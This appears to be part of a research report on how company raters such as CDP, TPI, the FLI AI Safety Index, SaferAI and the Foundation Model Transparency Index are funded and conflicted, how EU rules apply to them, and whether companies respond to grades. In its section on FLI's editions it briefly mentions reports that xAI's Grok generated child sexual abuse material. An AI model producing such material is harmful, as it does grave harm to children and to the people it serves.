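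Donors have influence too. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation, one of CDP's largest donors, had a representative on CDP's board of trustees. A donor that wants lower emissions has less reason than a rated company to want high grades, but it may well have views on which subjects CDP should score.

### The sale to Permira

On 11 June 2026, CDP (2026) announced that it would split in two. A commercial company, still called CDP, would run the questionnaire and sell data. A new charity, the CDP Foundation, would work on the science behind the questions. Permira, a private equity firm, was buying a majority stake in the commercial company, but ESG Dive reported that neither side disclosed the price or how they would divide the ownership.

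*CDP formally splits into separate charitable and commercial entities* (Holder, 2026) reported on 1 December that CDP had completed its transition into a for-profit company and transferred its charitable operations to the foundation. Permira's purchase was part of the same transaction, so it has presumably closed too.

CDP's main argument for selling a majority stake is that it needed money for technology. It spent £19.1 million on fixed assets in the year to March 2024, mostly on the new platform. The platform then had faults that annoyed companies, hurt renewals and delayed the extra income it was meant to bring. CDP laid off around a fifth of its staff in 2025. Its chief executive, Sherry Madera, said its structure didn't allow the investment that users of its data wanted, according to Trellis' *CDP sells majority stake to private equity firm*. A charity can't sell shares in itself, and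 few donors want to pay for software every year.

CDP also argues that new regulation required it to change its structure, and that the split spares the foundation from spending its resources on compliance. These are reasons to separate the ratings business from other work, but not for a private equity firm to own most of that business.

Permira (2026) calls CDP a "gold-standard data platform" and promises to improve the reporting process and the analysis that customers get. The foundation will spend its proceeds from the sale on areas such as ocean health and plastics, which are unlikely to attract commercial investment soon.

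Critics worry that private equity firms put short-term profit first. Companies had already complained to CDP about fees, including those for collecting data from suppliers. When Trellis asked Madera in June whether the platform would become more expensive, she answered, "Let's discuss this in six months." *CDP's Permira Deal Signals A New Phase For Climate And Sustainability Data* (2026), by the research firm Verdantix, found the market divided over whether CDP could balance growth with its public mission. Verdantix sees the purchase as a bet that environmental data will be valuable for analysis. If so, CDP's owners will have a reason to charge for the data that outsiders need to check its grades.

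The foundation has some means of resisting. It keeps shares and board representation, has access to CDP's data, and will discuss joint decisions with the company in a shared committee. It also has its own chief executive, Beth Thoren, who came from the clothing company Patagonia, according to ESG Today's *CDP Appoints Beth Thoren as CEO of New CDP Foundation*. But its announced role is to help develop the questions, while the commercial side produces the scores. If the foundation proposed a demanding new question, the company could still give it little weight.

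The research on Moody's suggests checking whether CDP gradually becomes more generous to everyone, and whether it favours companies its owner has invested in. Golden Goose, an Italian shoe brand that Permira bought in 2020 and later agreed to sell most of, paid CDP's enhanced fee in 2025. Researchers could compare the CDP grades and TPI levels of the same companies before and after the CDP sale, much as Kedia and colleagues compared Moody's with S&P. The grades CDP published on 2 December are a useful baseline because companies had to submit their answers months before the deal closed.

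### Who pays for TPI

Pension funds and fund managers finance the TPI Centre's research at the London School of Economics, and LSEG supplies the data for its Management Quality scores. Rated companies don't pay for their assessments. The investors want to know which companies are likely to cope with the shift away from fossil fuels, so they mostly want accurate ratings. An investor with a large stake in one oil company might want that company to get a flattering rating, but a pension fund with small stakes in many companies gains less from any single rating.

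LSEG has more complicated interests. It sells the scores to its own customers, and its index business uses TPI's assessments to decide how much of each company to include in a share index. It also owns the London Stock Exchange, so some of the companies it assesses pay it to list their shares. TPI's yes-or-no indicators and reliance on public documents limit the damage these interests could do, because a company's rivals or critics can look up the evidence and complain.

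TPI and CDP are also linked through LSEG. Hideo Tomita, LSEG's vice chair for Japan, joined CDP's board of trustees in June 2025, and LSEG uses companies' CDP responses to fill gaps in its TPI data.

An AI rater that copied TPI's funding would have to choose carefully which investors fund it. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. All three also develop models, and SaferAI has scored their frameworks. A group of pension funds would have a weaker financial interest in any one developer, though they would still own shares in Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

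### FLI's donors and campaigns

FLI doesn't charge the companies it grades. Most of its money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it digital coins then worth about $665 million on paper. A gift that large lets FLI publish harsh grades without worrying about next year's income. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI, but FLI still gave xAI an F.

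Some of FLI's founders have personal ties to the companies at the top of its table. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Victoria Krakovna, another co-founder, is a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. FLI's outside panel exists partly to keep such ties from influencing the grades. But FLI's staff still choose the indicators and prepare the evidence, so it should disclose these ties next to the results.

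FLI's campaigning is a bigger problem for its credibility than its donors are. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 it organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. FLI's index then included an indicator on whether companies had endorsed that statement. Another indicator gives companies credit for answering FLI's own survey.

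Both indicators are defensible, because survey answers give the public information it wouldn't otherwise have, and a company's position on superintelligence may reveal something about its priorities. But a company can endorse a statement without changing anything it does, and a developer could run excellent tests yet oppose a ban because it thinks less careful countries would ignore the ban. The survey indicator also rewards a company twice if its answers describe good practices.

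FLI can reply that its outside reviewers are free to ignore an indicator they find irrelevant, and that the survey indicator would count for very little even if they all used it. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that FLI rigs its ranking, but it doesn't quite settle the matter because readers can't tell whether the reviewers ignored these indicators. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, signed the superintelligence statement himself. FLI could easily remove the problem by publishing both facts about each company separately from the material reviewers grade.

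### SaferAI's work for G42 and AI Lab Watch's lack of funds

SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework and later ranked it third out of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for the marks, so a sceptical reader can check whether G42's text deserves them.

G42's rank may be entirely fair. SaferAI's specialists in risk management told it what a good framework contains, and that advice may have helped it write a better one than most of its competitors. But G42 could also have ranked as high if SaferAI's researchers were more generous to ideas they recognised as their own, or if G42 learned which phrases score well on the checklist. Whether G42 paid for the help makes little difference, since people like to see their advice succeed. FLI doesn't grade G42, so its panel provides no second opinion. SaferAI could have asked an outsider to score that one framework,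 or listed G42 separately from the ranking.

Advice like this is useful, and the industry would be worse off if everyone who understood safety frameworks refused to help write them. A conflict of interest arises only when the same organisation both advises a developer and grades it.

Nobody could pressure AI Lab Watch by threatening to withdraw funding, but it had no staff to continue the work after Zach Stein-Perlman moved on. A rater needs enough dependable funding to publish next year's edition, or developers can wait for it to disappear.

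### Assessors who work inside developers

Raters that rely on findings from embedded assessors also take on those assessors' conflicts of interest. METR says it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, but it has used significant amounts of free computing credits from them. Credits are much better than a fee, because METR can't pay its staff with them. But METR still depends on developers for computing it needs, and they could stop providing it.

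Other assessors have closer commercial ties to developers. Goodfire, a start-up working inside OpenAI, is partly owned by OpenAI's direct competitor Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also makes money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so it would lose business if a bad report put customers off.

FLI's latest survey asks developers about their financial ties to assessors, and a rater could ask the assessors too. The rater should ask about free access, shareholdings and other contracts as well as fees. If an assessor has money at stake, the rater could give less weight to its reassuring findings and perhaps more to its critical ones, since the assessor had a reason to withhold them.

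### What the EU's rules on ESG ratings require

The EU's ESG Ratings Regulation has applied since 2 July 2026. It defines an ESG rating as an opinion, a score or both about an organisation or financial product, whatever the rater calls it. The rating must concern environmental, social and human rights, or governance factors, including risks from them and effects on them. It must also use an established methodology and a defined system of ranked categories.

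Providers that fall under the regulation need permission from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises them. They also have to follow rules on independence:

- They can't offer consulting or auditing from the legal entity that issues the ratings.
- They must identify conflicts of interest, and prevent them or manage and disclose them.
- Analysts who work on a company's rating can't negotiate fees with that company.
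- They must publish information about their methods and let a company point out factual errors before they first issue its rating.

CDP falls under these rules because it charges companies to disclose. According to its *Regulatory Compliance and Governance*, CDP has applied for authorisation through a company in Berlin, which will also ask to endorse the scores produced by a sister company in Britain. CDP is also moving its consulting work into a separate legal entity, so the same entity will no longer both advise a company and score it. But if the two entities have the same owner, that owner still profits when a company buys advice in the hope of a better score.

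### Whether an AI safety grade is an ESG rating

FLI's overall grade seems to fit the definition because it is an opinion about a company, given on a scale from F to A+ using a published method. One of its six domains covers legal structure and whistleblowing, which are ordinary governance subjects, and another covers privacy and other harms to people. The definition depends on a rating's subject rather than its audience, though a lawyer might still object that the EU wrote the regulation for financial markets, while FLI writes for the public.

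SaferAI's score is a harder case. A quarter of it concerns governance and the rest concerns how a company handles risks to society, which probably makes it social enough to meet that part of the definition. SaferAI could argue that it rates a document rather than a company, but this argument looks weak because it publishes the result as a ranking of companies. It could also argue that a percentage isn't a set of ranking categories. FAR.AI's leaderboard is further from the definition because it ranks models, and the regulation covers ratings of organisations and financial products.

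A rater that fits the definition may still not need permission. The regulation exempts non-profits that publish ratings for non-commercial purposes, as long as they don't charge the rated companies or the users. FLI and SaferAI publish their grades free of charge, so the exemption should cover them. The regulation also shouldn't apply to FLI because it is an American organisation, and providers outside the EU are covered only if they distribute ratings there by subscription or some other contract. AI Lab Watch would fall outside the regulation because a provider has to be a legal person and Stein-Perlman never incorporated the site.

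SaferAI, which is based in Paris, would lose the exemption if it began charging developers for their ratings. Assuming its scores count as ESG ratings, it would then have to apply to ESMA, although small providers can start with a lighter temporary registration. If helping a company like G42 write a framework counted as consulting, SaferAI could no longer do that from the legal entity that scores the company. The rules could also cover FLI if it sold a rating under contract to a European company such as Mistral.

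The same would happen if either charged users, for example by selling investors early access to the grades. A rater that wants to stay outside the regulation therefore needs donations, public money or other income that doesn't come from selling its ratings, even if banks and insurers come to rely on its work.

Authorisation might be worth the trouble for a rater that takes developers' money, because it would bring outside supervision that no AI rater has now. But the regulation bars ESMA from interfering with the content or methods of ratings. A supervised rater could disclose its fees, separate its consultants from its analysts, and still choose criteria that its paying customers find easy to meet.

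## Whether rated companies change their behaviour

A rating can lead a company to disclose more or to change what it does. It can also lead investors, customers, staff or regulators to treat the company differently. A developer might respond to a bad grade by publishing its whistleblowing policy, for example, but this protects staff better only if managers follow the policy. A hospital that uses the developer's products might switch to another supplier because of the grade, even if the developer changes nothing.

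There is a lot of evidence that ratings affect what companies disclose, some evidence that they affect how companies behave, and less evidence on whether anyone else acts on an AI developer's grade.

### Environmental ratings and pollution

In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies rated by KLD, whose environmental ratings helped investors choose "socially responsible" shares. They expected poor ratings to prompt the most improvement, especially at companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Many companies got their first rating because KLD widened its coverage during the period studied, not because of anything they had just done.

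The researchers found that companies that got a poor first rating from KLD improved more on toxic emissions than those KLD had rated better or hadn't rated. The difference came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve.

Part of this improvement might have happened anyway. A company is more likely to get a poor rating after an unusually dirty year, and its next year will probably be cleaner with or without a rating. The unrated companies are a fair comparison only if they had been just as dirty.

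Ratings may also affect unrated companies. In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (2015), Sharkey and Bromley studied how companies' emissions changed when KLD rated more of their peers. Emissions often fell, although this varied with whether a company had a rating, whether that rating was good, and how much competition and regulation it faced. If unrated companies respond too, comparing them with rated ones will understate the effect of ratings. The problem is worse in AI, because almost every leading developer has a grade and the rest compete with them.

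Two other studies help to separate the effects of disclosure from those of grades. Benedikt Downar and colleagues studied a 2013 British rule that required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. These companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies that the rule didn't cover. Reporting was mandatory, so the result can't be due to cleaner companies volunteering. But the rule didn't grade companies, so the study shows only that disclosure can change conduct.

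Florian Berg, Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel studied changes in MSCI's ESG ratings. After a downgrade, funds with an ESG strategy held less of a company's stock, and its share price did worse over the long run. But the researchers found no significant effect on the company's capital spending, and companies adjusted their practices only on governance, not on environmental or social issues.

None of these studies tested CDP's grades or TPI's levels. The effect of CDP's grades is especially hard to study because companies can decline to answer its questionnaire. Suppose companies that answer cut their emissions by 10% over five years, and those that don't cut theirs by 4%. The whole difference could arise because companies that already planned cuts were more willing to answer. A better test would compare companies that just reached the minimum score for a B with companies that just missed it.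 The two groups should be very similar apart from the grade, but a researcher would need the companies' scores as well as their letter grades.

### A second audit of face recognition

Face recognition provides one of the clearest cases of AI companies changing a product after a public assessment. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii in 2017 and found that their accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three again and added Amazon and Kairos. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the three original companies had considerably reduced the gaps, while the two new ones had gaps about as large as the original three had shown in 2017.

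This design is better than most because the two new companies show roughly what might have happened without an audit. It also measures how products performed rather than what companies wrote about them. But with only five companies, the difference between the two groups may have had other causes. The audit also named a specific fault that engineers could fix and outsiders could test again, an advantage that AI safety raters lack.

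### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed record of how AI developers respond to repeated scoring. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check whether each developer discloses 100 pieces of information, such as the size of its training data and the energy it used. The index doesn't measure safety directly, and a company can score well by disclosing bad news. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the team said it hoped companies would become more transparent.

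| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest and lowest | 54 and 12 | 85 and 33 | 95 and 14 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that filed their own report | None; the team searched public sources | 14 of 19 contacted | 7 of 23 contacted |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 100, of which 9 are unchanged |

The average scores seem to show companies disclosing more and then less, but much of both changes comes from how the team ran the index.

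In 2024 the indicators stayed the same, but the team asked companies to file reports instead of searching for the information itself. Companies could now get credit for facts that had been hard to find, and could publish new ones in the report. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, equal to about two-thirds of the total 21-point rise. For example, AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process, and AI21 Labs and Writer both disclosed the carbon emissions from building their models.

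Other gains were less impressive. The score for data labour, which covers the people companies pay to create training data, rose from 17% to 50%. Much of that rise came from three developers that said they didn't use outside workers. The other eleven scored 36%. Companies also responded unevenly, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one.

The fall in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced 55 indicators and changed 36 more, often to make them stricter. A company could previously earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The title of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* doesn't mention the new criteria, but the text does so before reporting the lower scores.

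The team also scored different companies. Comparing the same companies in both years makes the fall much smaller:

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored in each year | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that filed their own report in both years | 56 | 54 | −2 |

Most of the fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored. The four that the team scored for the first time in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The average for the seven that filed reports both times changed little because large rises and falls offset each other. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Because the indicators became stricter, companies whose scores fell slightly may have been disclosing as much as before.

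Reports that the team compiled also scored about half as much as those that companies wrote themselves. The team may have missed information, or companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive. To distinguish these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something necessarily public, such as a change log. Companies that wrote their own report met 4.6 of these on average and the others met 3.5, so secrecy seems to explain part of the gap.

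Individual disclosures give better evidence of change than average scores do, because changes in scoring don't affect them. Three companies became less open on specific points. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither disclosed this information in 2025. Meta had disclosed the number and type of chips it used, but later gave only the type and the total hours of use.

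The index also prompted some new disclosures. Most American developers had promised the White House to protect their model weights from theft, but an earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised this had published nothing about their security measures by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they assessed now disclosed such measures, and say that the index led some of them to do so. This is good evidence that a rating can get companies to describe their security, though it doesn't show that any of them improved it.

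### FLI's four editions

The AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as disclosure, so its trend should be more informative about safety. Six companies have appeared in every edition, Z.ai under its former name Zhipu AI in the early ones:

| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
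| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

Four of the six companies scored higher in July 2026 than in late 2024, while xAI and Z.ai scored lower. Most of the gains came early, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was still making large changes to its indicators. The last two editions are easier to compare because FLI kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two, on major incidents and military use. Six of the eight reviewers stayed on the panel, and one joined.

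Between those editions, the average score of the eight companies graded in both fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and only Meta improved. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai fell below that score. Its grades rose for safety framework and information sharing, two domains where publishing more helps. Its Current Harms grade fell, possibly because the two new indicators are both in that domain.

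Anthropic's overall score barely moved, but its grades fell in Risk Assessment and Information Sharing and rose in the other four domains. Reviewers criticised it for withdrawing its promise to pause, but its Safety Frameworks grade still rose from C+ to B-, perhaps because they gave it credit for its new commitments. Someone who saw only that grade would have concluded that the framework had simply improved.

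xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The reports that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material can't explain that through the Current Harms grade, because xAI already had an F there in December. It lost most ground in Governance, which went from a D to an F, and Information Sharing, which went from a C to a D.

The panel may also have become stricter. DeepSeek and Z.ai, like xAI, went from a D to an F in Governance. FLI had little evidence about how these companies treat whistleblowers, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that. Some found almost nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. If a reviewer who gave credit for the absence of reports left the panel, a company's grade could fall even if its behaviour hadn't changed.

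The scores can't show whether the index improved the industry's behaviour, because there is no comparable group of ungraded developers and new laws took effect over the same period. A more useful test is whether companies did what FLI asked.

### What companies did after FLI's advice

The Future of Life Institute gave each company recommendations in December 2025 and noted some promises that companies had made. Seven months later, the results were mixed:

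| Company | Request or promise in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Answer FLI's survey | Done |
| Anthropic | Had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy soon | Published |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Make the thresholds in their frameworks measurable | FLI asked again |
| xAI | Define how it will act on signs of risk | No procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision |
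| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | Publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy | Neither published |

In the two successes, companies disclosed something that already existed or answered questions. The requests that companies didn't meet would have limited what they could do later or required more work.

Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a change that FLI helped bring about. Anthropic answered FLI's survey questions about whistleblowing and promised to publish the policy, which it had done by July. But California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people in the industry who want to raise concerns, was also working on the issue and helped FLI assess the policies. Anthropic may have responded to FLI, the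 law or the non-profit, or it may have planned to publish anyway.

OpenAI had already published its policy, but FLI reported in July 2025 that the company did so only after journalists revealed that it had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Bad publicity about one practice, rather than a grade, seems to have led OpenAI to publish the policy.

Companies' safety practices sometimes got worse despite FLI's attention. In December, FLI marked Anthropic down for leaving a human uplift trial out of its latest round of testing. By the following July, no company had run such a trial on the flagship model that FLI assessed.

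### How companies answer their grades

Some developers reply that the rater has missed most of their work. When FLI and SaferAI both published critical ratings in July 2025, Google DeepMind told the Guardian that the ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account. Mistral objected to FLI's whole approach after coming last in 2026. When Reuters asked xAI about its December 2025 grade, it received an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies".

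Google DeepMind may be right, but its complaint would carry more weight if it named the work that the raters missed.

Companies that take part can raise their scores a lot by disputing details. In the 2025 transparency index, the team sent each company its draft scores and invited corrections. The final scores were 9.7 points higher on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Most of the changes came from points that companies had raised, so a company that can spare a few staff to respond can outscore an equally open rival that doesn't.

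Others decline to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year. One company told the team that it wasn't an AI developer, and another that its staff were too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit business-to-business companies, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

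Companies that do reply may explain why they withhold information instead of disclosing it. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons. It said, for example, that figures on computing power could help competitors, or people with bad intentions, work out how it builds its models. These answers earn no points, but outsiders can dispute them.

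Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to be highly transparent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took five of the seven middle places in the 2025 index. If this explanation is right, a ranking will push companies away from last place but do little to improve the leaders. News coverage may encourage this, since it tends to focus on who came first and last. The summary of AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), for instance, opens with Anthropic's first place, although Anthropic earned only a C+.

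### Who could make an AI grade matter

TPI has an advantage because its founders also use its assessments. In 2020 the Church of England Pensions Board, which helped to start TPI, put £600 million into a fund that follows an index based partly on those assessments. A company with a poor assessment gets less weight in the index, or is left out, without anyone having to argue each case.

Shareholders have less influence over AI developers, even those listed on a stock exchange. The founders of Meta and of Google's parent company hold special shares that give them far more votes than their investment alone would. A pension fund could still ask Meta's board why the company got a D+, but couldn't outvote Mark Zuckerberg.

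Wan and colleagues report that the first transparency index of AI companies influenced the disclosure rules of the EU's AI Act and a bill introduced in the US Congress. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the EU's code of practice. Influencing laws could be the most effective way for a rating to change companies' behaviour, because a law applies even to companies that ignore their grades. It also makes a rating's later effects harder to measure. The index's team matched its 2025 indicators on training data to the information the EU now requires and expects scores to rise as a result, but that rise would be due mostly to the law.

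The Future of Life Institute says policymakers and practitioners rely on its index, and asks regulators how to make it more useful to them. A regulator could reasonably use a low grade to decide which company to inspect first, but would find it much harder to justify a fine based on a panel's confidential judgements.

Business customers may already influence how much developers disclose. In the 2025 transparency index, three companies that sell mainly to businesses had the highest scores: IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. No other company scored above 46. Wan and colleagues think this is partly because a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know more about it. IBM advertises its models on these grounds. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues put in the same group, scored only 39, so having business customers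 doesn't guarantee openness. Customers' interest in knowing more about a model also doesn't show that they consult the index.

An insurer would have little basis for charging higher premiums to developers with low grades, or to businesses that use their models, until someone shows that these customers make more claims.

Staff could matter more in AI than in most industries, because developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety. Bommasani and colleagues argue that an index gives employees who already want change a specific target to press for. They cite Lauren Kogen's research on a ranking of 26 technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the ranking organisation's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. People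 involved in such a ranking may overstate its importance, but they can describe internal arguments that outsiders would not see.

A powerful customer can also penalize a company for practices that raters favor. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. The institute's reviewers praised Anthropic's limits on surveillance, and that praise helped its grade in one of six domains.
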